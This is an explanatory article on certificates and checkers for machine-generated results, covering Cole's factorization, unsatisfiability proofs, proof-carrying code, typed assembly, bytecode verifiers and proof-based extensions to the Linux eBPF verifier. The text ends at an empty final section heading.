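# Proof-carrying code and checkable certificates for machine-generated artifacts

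## Producers, certificates and checkers

In computer science, a certificate is data that accompanies an output and lets a program confirm a stated property of that output. The producer, which may be a compiler, a solver, a person or an AI model, makes both the output and the certificate. The checker is the program that reads the certificate and accepts or rejects it. People rely on the checker's verdict, so they do not have to trust the producer. The meaning of the verdict depends on the specification, which is the formal statement of the property. Proof-carrying code, a 1996 scheme for running untrusted code, uses this arrangement, but the idea is older than computers.

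Certificates save work because a producer usually has to search and a checker does not. The producer may try millions of candidates over several weeks and discard all but one. The checker can ignore the discarded work because it has no bearing on whether the result is right. How the producer found the result doesn't matter either. A factor of a number can be checked by division, whether it came from a theorem, a buggy program or a lucky guess. For some properties, however, no known certificate takes less work to check than redoing the computation, and no one has been able to state others formally.

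### A factorization worked by hand

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1 (147,573,952,589,676,412,927) as a prime. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas announced that his calculations indicated otherwise, but his method tests whether a number is prime without finding any factors, so a doubtful reader could only check the result by repeating the calculation.

The American mathematician Frank Cole went looking for the factors themselves. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, first worked out which numbers could possibly divide 2^67 − 1: any factor must leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 on division by 1,608, and further conditions of this kind eliminate most of what is left. He sifted the first sixteen million numbers this way and found nothing. (The smaller factor turned out to lie about twelve times further out.) He then tried to write the number as a difference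 of two squares, a² − b², because that always splits into (a − b)(a + b). Conditions on a narrowed the candidates to a sequence with gaps of more than a billion, and more sifting left a single term of it. That gave a = 381,015,982,504 and b = 380,822,274,783, and hence

2^67 − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

A reader can check this by multiplying a nine-digit number by a twelve-digit one. Schoolbook multiplication takes 108 one-digit products and some addition, and requires no knowledge of how Cole found the factors. According to a well-known anecdote repeated by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Cole presented the result to the American Mathematical Society without speaking. He worked out 2^67 − 1 on one side of the board and multiplied the factors on the other, and the two results agreed. Years later, he supposedly said the search had taken him "three years of Sundays."

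Computers have widened the gap between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking it. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives a 270-digit challenge number and its two 135-digit factors, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude on September 19, 2026. The search took ten days and as much computation as a single graphics processor would do in about 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A laptop can check the result by multiplying the factors, which takes well under a second.

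The multiplication proves that 2^67 − 1 is not prime and that these two numbers divide it. Showing that the two factors are themselves prime requires separate evidence.

### Answers of yes and answers of no

Cole's factors are a witness, a certificate that is itself the object claimed to exist. A path through a maze is another. Logical formulas show more clearly when witnesses are available, and much of practical checking reduces to questions about formulas.

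The formula "(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y)" is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true or false for each variable makes the whole formula true. Setting both x and y to true works, and anyone can confirm this by checking each of the three parts.

Adding a fourth part, "(not x or not y)", makes the formula unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment makes the whole formula true, because each of the four possible assignments makes one of the parts false.

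Programs called SAT solvers decide whether a satisfying assignment exists for formulas with thousands or millions of variables. If one exists, the solver can print it, but otherwise there is no such object to print. A reader can check every assignment of two variables, but 300 variables have more possible assignments than the observable universe has atoms. Recht (2026) explains in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* that a solution is itself proof that one exists, whereas showing that none exists requires ruling out all of them.

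In security work, the negative answers are often the ones people want. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) lists examples: no attack on a protocol, no timing leak in a hardware design, no input that violates a policy. "Optimal" is also a negative answer, since it means that no better solution exists. If a solver wrongly reports an attack, users soon discover the error because the attack it prints doesn't work, but a wrong report that no attack exists gives them nothing to inspect. Philipp found four solvers, including the widely used z3, that return wrong "unsatisfiable" answers.

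The remedy is to make the producer supply a proof. The four-part formula, which Philipp also uses, has a short one. If x is false, the first part requires y to be true, but then the second part fails. If x is true, the third part requires y to be true, but then the fourth part fails. A checker can follow this argument line by line without searching. Proofs of the same general kind exist for formulas with far too many assignments to enumerate, though the proofs can become very long.

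Sometimes a "no" answer has a certificate that looks like a witness. When Cole's sifting turned up no factor below sixteen million, his readers had to take his word for it. The finished factorization let them check the claim, because a number has only one factorization into primes. Once a reader has confirmed that both of Cole's factors are prime, it follows that there is no smaller factor. Recht makes the same observation about factoring in general, and adds that nobody knows an efficient way to factor, even though both "yes" and "no" answers can be checked quickly.

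### Solvers with arithmetic, and proof assistants

Formulas about programs usually involve numbers as well as true and false. An SMT solver decides whether a formula can be made true when its parts may refer to arithmetic, fixed-width machine numbers and other mathematical theories. It can therefore determine that "x > 0 and x < 0" is impossible, whereas a SAT solver would treat the two parts as unrelated statements that might both be true.

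Some claims need arguments that no solver finds on its own. For these, people or programs can write formal proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, where every step must follow the rules of logic. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks every proof, no matter which other part helped construct it.

A formal proof could in theory be checked by hand, but it generally has so many steps that computers do the checking (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Users do not write all those steps either. In Lean they write a script of commands, many of which run their own searches. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Lean runs the script to produce an explicit proof object, which it passes to the kernel. So the user and the commands together are the producer, the proof object is the certificate, and the statement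 of the theorem is the specification. A faulty command can at worst build an object that the kernel rejects. According to the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean*, most systems of this type can also export the proof object for a different program to check.

A proof checker can do much more of the checking than the reader does. *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$* (Rousseau, 2026) proves that a factoring method exists whose running time grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number N. The proof is about 35,000 lines of Lean, and Rousseau posted it ahead of a separate paper that will explain it. Lean checks the proof, so a reader who wants to know what has been proved only needs to study 13 lines and the definitions they use from Lean's standard mathematical library.

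### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

A checker is sound if it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A checker or certificate format is complete if every true claim of the intended kind has an acceptable certificate.

A checker for factorizations shows that soundness and completeness are separate properties. It reads a number N and two proposed factors, and accepts if both factors are greater than 1 and their product is N. If the programmer stores everything in 64-bit machine words that silently drop any higher bits, 2^67 − 1 turns into 2^64 − 1. The checker then accepts 3 × 6,148,914,691,236,517,205 as a factorization of 2^67 − 1, so it is unsound, because 3 does not divide 2^67 − 1. A crude repair is to reject every number that does not fit in 64 bits. The repaired checker no longer accepts anything false, but it is incomplete because it rejects Cole's correct factorization.

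That trade is nearly always worth making, because wrongly accepting a certificate does much more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A rejection leaves the user no worse informed than before, and the producer can try another certificate or the user can fall back on a slower method. A wrong acceptance defeats the purpose of checking, since people then act on a false claim that they had good reason to believe. Philipp accordingly treats a verdict of "not certified" as making no claim, and counts the rejection of a correct certificate as a loss of coverage, not of soundness. To be useful, a checker must also be complete, or nearly so, since one that rejects everything is still sound.

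In practice, soundness depends on the whole trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee its claim: the checker, the specification, the parser that reads the input, the compiler that translated the checker, and the hardware that runs it. The specification is easy to overlook. If the factorization checker omits the requirement that both factors exceed 1, it accepts 1 × N as a valid factorization of every N, including primes, even though its arithmetic is correct.

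Philipp's system, in which AI agents write checkers for the answers of solvers, comes with an explicit list of what remains trusted. It includes the Isabelle kernel, two compilers, the parsers, people's review of the specifications, and the few lines of code that print the verdict. Those few lines are on the list for good reason. In one experiment Philipp deliberately swapped the checker's calls for reporting success and failure. The damaged program still passed its own formal verification, and it printed "verified" on every certificate it had rejected. (Philipp then extended the verification to cover those calls, though not the code inside them that does the printing.)

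The producer and the certificate stay outside the trusted base, however large they are. A sound checker will reject a false claim no matter how carefully a hostile producer crafts the certificate. The checker itself must be trusted, so it helps to keep it small. Unlike a solver of several hundred thousand lines, a checker of a few hundred lines is short enough to review carefully or formally verify. A small checker can still have faults, and people have found faults in checkers too.

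### Certifying a program that never stops

A factorization is a finished object. Many claims concern what a program will do however long it runs, and there the usual certificate is an inductive invariant. Take this loop, with x and y as whole numbers:

```
x = 1
y = 1
repeat forever:
    y = y + x
    x = x + 1
```

The claim is that y never falls below 1. The loop never ends, so running it cannot confirm this. An inductive invariant is a property that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out the bad states. The first two conditions ensure that the property holds in every state the program reaches, so by the third, none of those states is bad.

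The obvious candidate, the claim "y is at least 1" itself, fails the condition about steps, although it holds at the start and rules out the bad states. From x = −5 and y = 1, one pass gives y = −4. The loop never reaches x = −5, but the candidate doesn't exclude it. The stronger property "x is at least 0 and y is at least 1" works. It holds at the start, where both are 1. If it holds before a pass, then the new y is at least 1 + 0 and the new x is at least 1, so it holds afterwards. It also excludes any y below 1.

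Finding the extra condition on x took a little insight, and for real programs this is the hard part. Checking took three short arguments about a single pass. An SMT solver can settle the argument about steps by looking for values of x and y that satisfy the property before the pass and violate it after. We hope the solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. This is again a "no" and may need its own certificate.

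The argument assumes whole numbers of unlimited size. If a machine stores y as a signed 32-bit integer that wraps around on overflow, y becomes negative in the 65,536th pass. The invariant is correct for the loop as specified, but the specification doesn't match that machine's arithmetic.

### Tests, signatures and reputations

Someone who runs the same loop for 10,000 passes on the 32-bit machine will see nothing wrong. A test covers only the cases that somebody tried, whereas an accepted certificate covers every case within the specification. Testing settles a claim only when there are few enough cases to try them all, as with the four assignments of x and y in the formula above.

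A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly these bytes and that nobody has altered them since. A false factorization will still pass signature verification if it is signed. The factors of RSA-896 need no signature, because if somebody changed a digit on Weis's page, their product would no longer equal RSA-896.

A producer's reputation may be good evidence of how reliable its work usually is, but it doesn't show whether a particular output is an exception. Mersenne was a serious scholar, yet he wrongly claimed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. Without a certificate, people may have only reputation and rumor to go on. In late November 2026, claims spread on social media that RSA encryption, which depends on the difficulty of factoring, had been broken. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the claims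 were false. Anyone who could factor numbers of the size RSA uses could easily have convinced doubters, even anonymously, by publishing the factors of a challenge number that large.

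## Proof-carrying code

Proof-carrying code is machine code that comes with a formal proof that it obeys the rules of the host, the system that receives and runs it. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University introduced it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) as a way for operating systems to run untrusted code. Some small programs run much faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices, but a fault there can damage the rest of the system. Operating systems therefore interpreted such code one instruction at a time or inserted extra instructions to check its memory accesses, and both methods slowed it down. Necula and Lee instead required the code's producer to prove in advance that every such check would succeed. The host checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed.

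### From machine code to a formula

The host first publishes a safety policy. It contains a precondition, which states what the code may assume when it starts, and a set of proof rules. It also contains a verification-condition generator, a program that reads machine code and computes a formula that, if true, guarantees the code is safe.

Necula and Lee defined safety precisely, using an imaginary version of a real processor, the DEC Alpha. The imaginary processor checks each address before reading or writing it, and gets stuck if the policy forbids the access. Code is safe if the imaginary processor never gets stuck running it. The real processor makes no such checks, but once a proof shows that they would all succeed, the code behaves the same without them.

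Their worked example concerns a table inside the operating system. Each process has an entry of two adjacent eight-byte words, a tag and a data word. The process may read both, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The host calls the process's code with the address of the tag in register r0, so the precondition is:

- r0 holds a valid 64-bit value;
- the addresses r0 and r0 + 8 are readable;
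- if mem[r0] ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable.

The code below adds 1 to the data word when that is allowed. Necula and Lee wrote it awkwardly on purpose, the way an optimizing compiler might. It loads the data before checking whether they are needed, and it reuses r0 for a different value. The right-hand column gives the condition that must hold just before each instruction.

| Instruction | Condition just before it |
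|---|---|
| 1. r1 ← r0 + 8 | r0 + 8 is readable; r0 + 8 − 8 is readable; if mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0, then r0 + 8 is writable |
| 2. r0 ← mem[r0 + 8] | r0 + 8 is readable; r1 − 8 is readable; if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, then r1 is writable |
| 3. r2 ← mem[r1 − 8] | r1 − 8 is readable; if mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0, then r1 is writable |
| 4. r0 ← r0 + 1 | if r2 ≠ 0, then r1 is writable |
| 5. if r2 = 0, go to 7 | if r2 ≠ 0, then r1 is writable |
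| 6. mem[r1] ← r0 | r1 is writable |
| 7. return | none |

The generator fills in this column from the bottom up. For a write to memory, it adds the requirement that the address be writable, and for a read, that it be readable. At a branch, it limits each requirement to the path where it matters. When an instruction puts a new value in a register, the generator takes the condition from the row below and replaces the register's name with the expression for that value, which is how r1 becomes r0 + 8 in the top row. The verification condition is that the precondition implies the top row for every value of r0 and all possible memory contents.

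The proof starts from the precondition, which guarantees that r0 + 8 is readable. The remaining conditions involve r0 + 8 − 8, which equals r0. In 64-bit arithmetic this holds only if r0 is a valid 64-bit value, so the precondition includes a clause requiring that. Since r0 is readable, so is r0 + 8 − 8. If the word stored there is not zero, then the tag is not zero, and r0 + 8 is writable by the precondition.

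The host recomputes the verification condition from the code it received, so an attacker gains nothing by supplying a proof about other code. If someone deletes instruction 5, the top row requires r0 + 8 to be writable whatever the tag is. The precondition does not imply this, so no valid proof exists. But if someone changes instruction 4 to add 2 instead of 1, the verification condition stays the same and the old proof still passes. The altered code is as safe as the original, although it computes the wrong number.

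This backward method applies directly only to code without loops, so the producer has to attach an inductive invariant to each loop. The generator cuts the loop at that point and treats the pieces as separate programs. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* gives the example of a function that adds up the numbers in a list, where the invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The host does not need to trust the invariant, because a wrong one leads to conditions that nobody can prove.

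### Checking a proof by checking types

To let a machine check such proofs, Necula and Lee wrote them in the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small typed language for describing logics. Ordinary programming languages use types to catch mistakes such as adding a number to a name. In LF, every formula F has its own type, pf F, and the expressions of that type are the proofs of F. Each proof rule is a typed constant. The rule for "and", for instance, takes proofs of P and R and produces an expression of type pf (P and R). An expression that misapplies a rule has no type, so a type checker rejects it.

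Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, gives a small example, a proof that F implies (F and F):

```
impi F (and F F) (λx : pf F. andi F F x x)
```

The part beginning with λ assumes a proof of F and names it x. The rule andi uses x twice to prove (F and F), and impi turns the result into a proof of the implication. The name x has no meaning outside its parentheses, so a producer cannot use the assumption anywhere else.

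The host checks a certificate by confirming that the expression has the type pf VC, where VC is the verification condition. Necula proved in 1997 that any expression that passes this check corresponds to a valid proof in the logic. The list of constants, which is separate from the checker, defines the logic, so a host can change its policy without changing the checker. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and took 1.4 milliseconds to check the proof for the table example.

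### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, small programs inside the operating-system kernel that check whether each incoming network packet should go to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and 16 bytes of scratch memory, and write only to the scratch memory. It also allowed only forward branches, so every filter was certain to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language. Their own theorem prover, which they called a toy, produced each proof in about 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no help.

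| Packets accepted | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon, using a 175-MHz Alpha workstation, and compared them with filters made safe in other ways. Filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which the operating system interpreted, took about ten times as long per packet as the proof-carrying filters. Filters in the safe subset of the language Modula-3 took about twice as long, as Necula reported in 1997. Software fault isolation, which inserts run-time checks into machine code, was the closest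 in speed, but the proof-carrying filters were still about 25% faster.

Checking the proof takes extra time at the start. The TCP filter made up that time after 1,200 packets when compared with BPF, 10,500 with Modula-3 and 28,000 with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

Some of the speed came from careful hand-coding rather than from the proofs. The BPF filters ran in an interpreter, and a compiler would have narrowed that gap. The comparison with software fault isolation is fairer because both sides used the same assembly code, and it shows a much smaller overhead from run-time checks. The safety policies still differed, however. To make fault isolation workable, Necula and Lee let those filters read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet, a looser policy than the one they had proved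 for their own filters.

They also tried a program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes the checksum of a packet header. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version in C, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. Their prover could not find the loop invariant, so they wrote it by hand.

### What the host still had to trust

The host must trust the generator, but not the producer's theorem prover or the certificate. If the generator misreads an instruction, the producer will prove the wrong formula, and the host will correctly check a proof that doesn't apply to what the processor does. The generator is a lot of code to trust. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, Appel (2001) put the one in a later system for Java at 23,000 lines of C.

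The proof rules also belong to the trusted base. When a policy concerns types, many of its rules describe how data are laid out in memory. In Necula's chapter, zero stands for the empty list, and one rule is that a nonzero list x points to a pair of words that hold the first element and the rest of the list. If the rule omitted the condition that x is nonzero, producers could prove that address 0 is safe to read. A full policy for Java had about 150 rules. The designers of such systems had proved their rules sound on paper, sometimes only for a simplified version.

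One remedy is to prove the generator correct. In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues did this for a general-purpose generator in the proof assistant Isabelle, then applied it to a simple assembly language and a policy against arithmetic overflow. Appel expected such a proof to be daunting for a full-scale generator and preferred to do without one.

### Machine instructions and types as definitions

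The alternative, foundational proof-carrying code, goes back to *A Semantic Model of Types and Machine Instructions for Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel and Felty, 1999). In this system, the host trusts only a general mathematical logic, a definition of what each machine instruction does, and a definition of safety. The producer has to prove everything else, including the typing rules.

Each instruction is modeled as a relation between the machine's state before it runs and the state after. The relation for a load requires the address to be readable, so a forbidden load has no next state, as on Necula and Lee's imaginary processor. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state. This definition applies directly to the program as a list of integers in memory, so no verification-condition generator has to translate the program first.

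Types also have definitions. In Appel and Felty's first version, an address v holds a pair of types A and B if v and v + 1 are readable, the word at v has type A, and the word at v + 1 has type B. The rule for reading from a pair, which the host previously had to accept as an axiom, can now be proved from the definition in a line or two. If a producer gets a typing rule wrong, the proof of that rule fails and the host is in no danger. A producer can also add a type system for a new programming language without changing the host.

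Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, reported a trusted base of 2,668 lines, compared with 36,000 for SpecialJ, a Java system built on the older kind of proof-carrying code, and between 50,000 and 200,000 for various ordinary Java systems. The checker took up 803 of those lines, and the other 1,865 were the specification, most of it a description of the SPARC processor. They avoided library functions and pointed out that a skeptic who distrusted the C compiler could read the compiled checker, about 3,900 machine instructions. The comparison somewhat favors the new system, since SpecialJ was already running Java programs while the new checker had been tested on a library of lemmas for later use.

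Reducing what had to be trusted required more work on proofs. By 2001 the Princeton group had about 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, but their definitions did not yet cover everything in common programming languages. Appel and Felty's first definitions could not handle data that a program modifies after creating it. The obvious fix was circular. A type was a set of machine states, but to track which changes were allowed, each state had to record a type for every address in use. The collection of all types would then have had to be larger than itself. Appel wrote that this problem stumped them for over a year.

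They had a similar difficulty with some recursive types, including those that object-oriented programs depend on. Appel and David McAllester solved it by defining types through approximation, a technique now called step-indexing. A value belongs to a type "up to k" if no program that runs for fewer than k instructions can distinguish it from a true member of the type. Each definition refers only to smaller values of k, so it is not circular. According to Princeton University's project page *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the group had assembled all the components by 2005, six years after starting. Step-indexing has probably had more influence than the system it was made for. Iris and VST, two later systems for proving programs correct, use it.

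### Making the proofs smaller

LF proofs written out in full repeat the same formulas. The small proof above contains six copies of F, although the formula it proves has only three. For a chain of n copies of F joined by "and", the number of copies in the proof can reach n²/2. If F is a long formula about memory, the certificate quickly becomes too big to send, and the checker wastes time checking duplicates.

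Necula's solution, implicit LF, replaces the repeated parts with placeholders:

```
impi * * (λu : *. andi * * u u)
```

The checker has the formula that the proof should establish, because the host computed it. It matches F implies (F and F) against the type of impi, which fills in the first placeholders, and continues inward until all of them are filled. It does this during type checking, so it never has to build the full version of the proof. Oracle-based checking, a later refinement by Necula and Shree Rahul, also omits parts that the checker cannot determine with certainty. Where there are a few candidates, the certificate gives only the number of the right one.

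Both methods make the checker more complicated. Appel and colleagues wanted it as simple as possible, so they accepted larger proofs. They stored each proof as a graph in which a repeated expression appears once and other parts point to it. Their sample proof, 287,285 lines written out in full, became a graph of 4.2 million nodes, and type-checking it took 9.4 seconds on a 1-GHz PC. They planned to send general lemmas like those in the sample only once, which could make the certificate for a particular program much shorter but would add a few hundred lines to the checker.

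Encoding cannot prevent every kind of growth in proof size. Necula and Lee warned that a long run of branches with no loop between them can make the proof exponentially larger than the program. Extra invariants within the run keep the proof manageable by splitting it into pieces, but somebody has to supply them.

### Who writes the proofs

The 1996 paper won a best-paper award, and its central claim, that a host can check a safety proof in milliseconds, held up. Proof-carrying code nevertheless did not become a common way to distribute software. The main reason is probably that somebody has to produce the proofs, a problem Necula and Lee themselves identified. No algorithm can produce a proof for every program, and Necula and Lee's packet filters were an easy case because they had no loops. A producer who gets stuck can add run-time checks until the proof goes through, but this loses some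 of the speed that made the proof worthwhile. The producer does this work largely for the host's benefit and gets faster code in return, with a 25% gain over software fault isolation on packet filters.

In 1997 Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe would scale to realistic sizes, and put more hope in compilers that write the proof as they translate. Touchstone (described in a later section) was such a compiler. In *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software*, Necula (2001) listed a Java compiler that produces type-safety proofs among the major applications of proof-carrying code by then. A compiler can produce these proofs because the programmer has already written down types, and the invariants it needs are little more than the types of the registers in use. For the same reason, the proofs cover little beyond type and memory safety. Java's own checks gave users much the same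 protection, but with slower code or a larger trusted base.

The scheme itself allows richer policies. Necula's textbook chapter gives an example that forbids a program from sending anything over the network after it has read a local file. The generator keeps a record of past calls, and three new proof rules define when sending is still allowed. But each new set of rules needs a new soundness proof, and a person generally has to help with the proofs for policies that go beyond the source language's types. Necula admitted that he had chosen his own rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", and hosts would have to agree on a common logic, since a proof is useless to a host that does not accept its rules.

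Even the packet filters had a weak specification. Their policy placed no condition on the value a filter returns, so a filter that discarded every packet would have passed. Demand for fast, safe code inside the operating-system kernel continued. BPF's successor in the Linux kernel, eBPF, relies on a verifier that must establish that a program is safe without being given a proof, and researchers have since proposed letting eBPF programs carry proofs too.

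## Bytecode verifiers, typed assembly and the Linux kernel

Few hosts ever required proofs in formal logic, but automatic checks on incoming code became routine. Web browsers, Java systems and the Linux kernel all run such a check when they load a program. The Java and WebAssembly checks rely on types, which a compiler can supply as a certificate with little extra work. For eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, Linux receives only the code. It has to find the invariants itself, and it often rejects programs that are safe.

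### Types on registers and labels

Greg Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew introduced typed assembly language in 1998. It is assembly code in which every label (a place that other code can jump to) lists the types that registers must have on arrival. These lists are the certificate. The program below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to r1 and returns the total in r3:

```
start: {r1: int, r4: code{r3: int}}
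    r3 ← 0
    jump loop
loop:  {r1: int, r3: int, r4: code{r3: int}}
    if r1 = 0, jump done
    r3 ← r3 + r1
    r1 ← r1 − 1
    jump loop
done:  {r3: int, r4: code{r3: int}}
    jump r4
```

The type code{r3: int} describes the address of code that expects an integer in r3, so r4 holds the caller's return address. The checker assumes the types listed at each label and tracks how each instruction below it changes them. At every jump, it confirms that the current types meet the target's requirements. After r3 ← 0, for example, r1 and r3 are integers and r4 is still a return address, as the label "loop" requires. If someone inserted r4 ← 7 into the loop, the jump back would fail the check, because r4 would then be an integer.

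The list at "loop" is an inductive invariant, like the ones that producers of proof-carrying code had to attach to their loops. Here it needs no separate proof, because the checker can confirm each step from the types alone. Morrisett and his colleagues showed how a compiler can write the lists by keeping the source program's types through every stage of translation from a functional language to assembly. But these types guarantee less than a proof in logic can. The type int does not limit the size of a number, so an array access still needs a run-time check or a richer type system.

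### One pass instead of many

Java compilers produce bytecode, instructions for an imaginary machine. The original Java verifier had to infer the types of a method's local variables. For example, a variable might hold an Integer when a loop starts and a String after each pass. The verifier first checks the loop body with the variable typed as Integer. At the end of the body, it finds that a String can also reach the top of the loop, so it changes the type to Object, which covers both, and checks the body again. Nested loops can require many such rounds.

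A stack map makes this search unnecessary. For each place a branch can lead to, the compiler records the types of the local variables and of the values on the machine's stack. In the example, it records that the variable holds an Object. The verifier can then read the code once, confirming that an Integer and a String are both Objects, and it rejects the code if the map is wrong. Sun Microsystems, the company that created Java, first used stack maps around 2000 for phones and other small devices, which had too little memory for the full search. Java 6 brought them to ordinary computers in 2006, and Java 7 made them compulsory for new class files in 2011.

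WebAssembly, a format that browsers use to run compiled code from websites, has the same information built in. Every block of code declares the types of the values it takes and leaves behind, and local variables have fixed types. A branch can only go to the end of a surrounding block or the start of a surrounding loop, so the validator has already read the types the target requires when it reaches the branch. It needs only one pass and can start before the whole file has arrived. These types do not limit addresses either, so the browser must keep the program inside its own memory at run time.

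### What the eBPF verifier does

People use eBPF for networking, monitoring and security. Before Linux runs an eBPF program, the kernel's verifier must establish that the program accesses memory safely and always finishes. As Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Keel*, the verifier follows the paths through the bytecode and records the range of possible values for each register, along with which bits must be 0 and which must be 1. If an instruction keeps only the last eight bits of a number, for example, the verifier records a range of 0 to 255 and zeros in all the higher bits. It allows a memory access if every offset in the range falls within the buffer. To save work, it stops following a path that reaches a state it has already covered, and it rejects the program if it hasn't finished checking after processing a million instructions.

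The verifier mostly tracks each register separately, so it can miss relationships between their values. Hao Sun of ETH Zurich, who designed one of the systems described below, gives an example from the monitoring tool Inspektor Gadget. The program checks that a number is at most 499 before using it as a position in a 501-byte table. The compiled code, however, checks a copy of the number, then uses the last nine bits of the original as the position. The verifier limits those bits only to 511, so it rejects the program. Sun found such rejections by compiling the same source code with different compilers and settings. Safe source code can therefore be rejected because of a choice the compiler made.

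The programmer then has to find out what went wrong. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, studied 235 rejections and found that the error message shows where verification stopped, but the program may have lost the necessary fact much earlier. In Sun's example, the message points to the table access, about a hundred instructions after the comparison.

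Accepting an unsafe program is more dangerous than rejecting a safe one. Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025) found 13 bugs in the verifier. Some frustrated even experienced developers, and others could let a program gain privileges or leak information. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), nobody had comprehensively studied whether the verifier is sound, which is harder to do because its code changes so much with every release. Researchers have verified parts of it, however. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues describe four years of automated verification of the code that tracks values in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*. The verifier's routine testing now includes a tool that checks the range analysis.

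### Two ranges and an 800-byte buffer

Cai and colleagues illustrate the loss of relations between registers with a program that writes two stack traces, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. A stack trace lists the functions that are currently running. The program calls a Linux function that writes at most a given number of bytes and returns the number it wrote, or a negative number if it fails:

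```
usize = write_trace(start of buffer, at most 800 bytes)
if usize < 0, stop
write_trace(start of buffer + usize, at most 800 − usize bytes)
```

The second trace begins at byte usize and has 800 − usize bytes available, so it ends by byte 800 and always fits.

The verifier correctly works out that usize lies in the range [0, 800]. It computes the range of 800 − usize, which is also [0, 800]. To find where the second write could end, it adds the two ranges and gets [0, 1600]. A total of 1600 would require usize to be 800 in one place and 0 in the other. The verifier has not recorded that both ranges depend on usize, so it rejects the program.

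An SMT solver can recover this connection. It receives a formula stating that usize is between 0 and 800 and that the second write ends after byte 800. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the write is safe. The solver's proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes:

| Steps | What they establish |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 800 < 800 is false; usize + (800 + −usize) = 800; 800 − usize = 800 + −usize |
| 3–22 | The second write starts at byte usize |
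| 23–24 | The second write ends at byte 800 at the latest |
| 25–29 | "The write ends after byte 800" is false |
| 30–31 | "The write ends after byte 800" follows from the formula |
| 32 | Contradiction |

Steps 3 to 22 are needed because the machine converts usize from 32 bits to 64 and back when it computes the address, and the proof has to show that this leaves the value unchanged. The proof never uses the range of usize, because the two occurrences of usize cancel whatever its value is.

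### Proofs on demand and proofs in advance

Putting an SMT solver inside the Linux kernel would greatly enlarge the trusted base. In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) proposed returning to proof-carrying code, with verification outside the kernel and a proof checker inside. According to Cai and colleagues, ExoBPF, an early project of this kind, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large. More recent systems keep the existing verifier and require a proof only where it cannot complete its check.

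Sun presented this idea in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof for an Enhanced Verifier* (2024), and it became the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). When the verifier is about to reject a program, BCF goes back over the instructions that led to the problem and records exactly what they compute. From this, Linux itself builds a formula like the one above, as the host does in Necula and Lee's scheme. Linux then pauses verification and sends the formula to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which runs the SMT solver cvc5 and returns a proof. If the proof passes the check, the verifier narrows its ranges, or drops a path that can never occur, and continues.

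Sun (2025) reported in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* that Linux with BCF accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Sun selected the 512 from 1,588 compiled files by removing any that the verifier had processed in the same way as another. Most of the differences among the 512 came from compiling the same projects in different ways, so the 79% acceptance rate may not hold for the rejections that programmers encounter in their own work.

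The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the largest took just under three seconds to check. Even a simple argument can have a long proof. In one of Sun's examples, a value can only be 0 or −134, but the path requires it to be −136. A person can see at once that this is impossible, but the solver's proof took 715 steps and 17,244 bytes.

Proof-Carrying BPF, which Cai and Nagarakatte introduced in 2026, moves the solver's work to compile time. The compiler runs its own copy of the verifier, finds the checks that the Linux verifier couldn't complete on its own, and stores proofs for them in the compiled file. The target machine can then load the program without running a solver or waiting for one. But a proof is valid only for the exact formula that Linux builds, so if the compiler's copy differs from the verifier on the target machine, some of the stored proofs may be useless there.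 BCF avoids this problem by generating each proof for the Linux system that requested it. Cai and colleagues report that the two systems allow the verifier to accept thousands of programs it previously rejected.

### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

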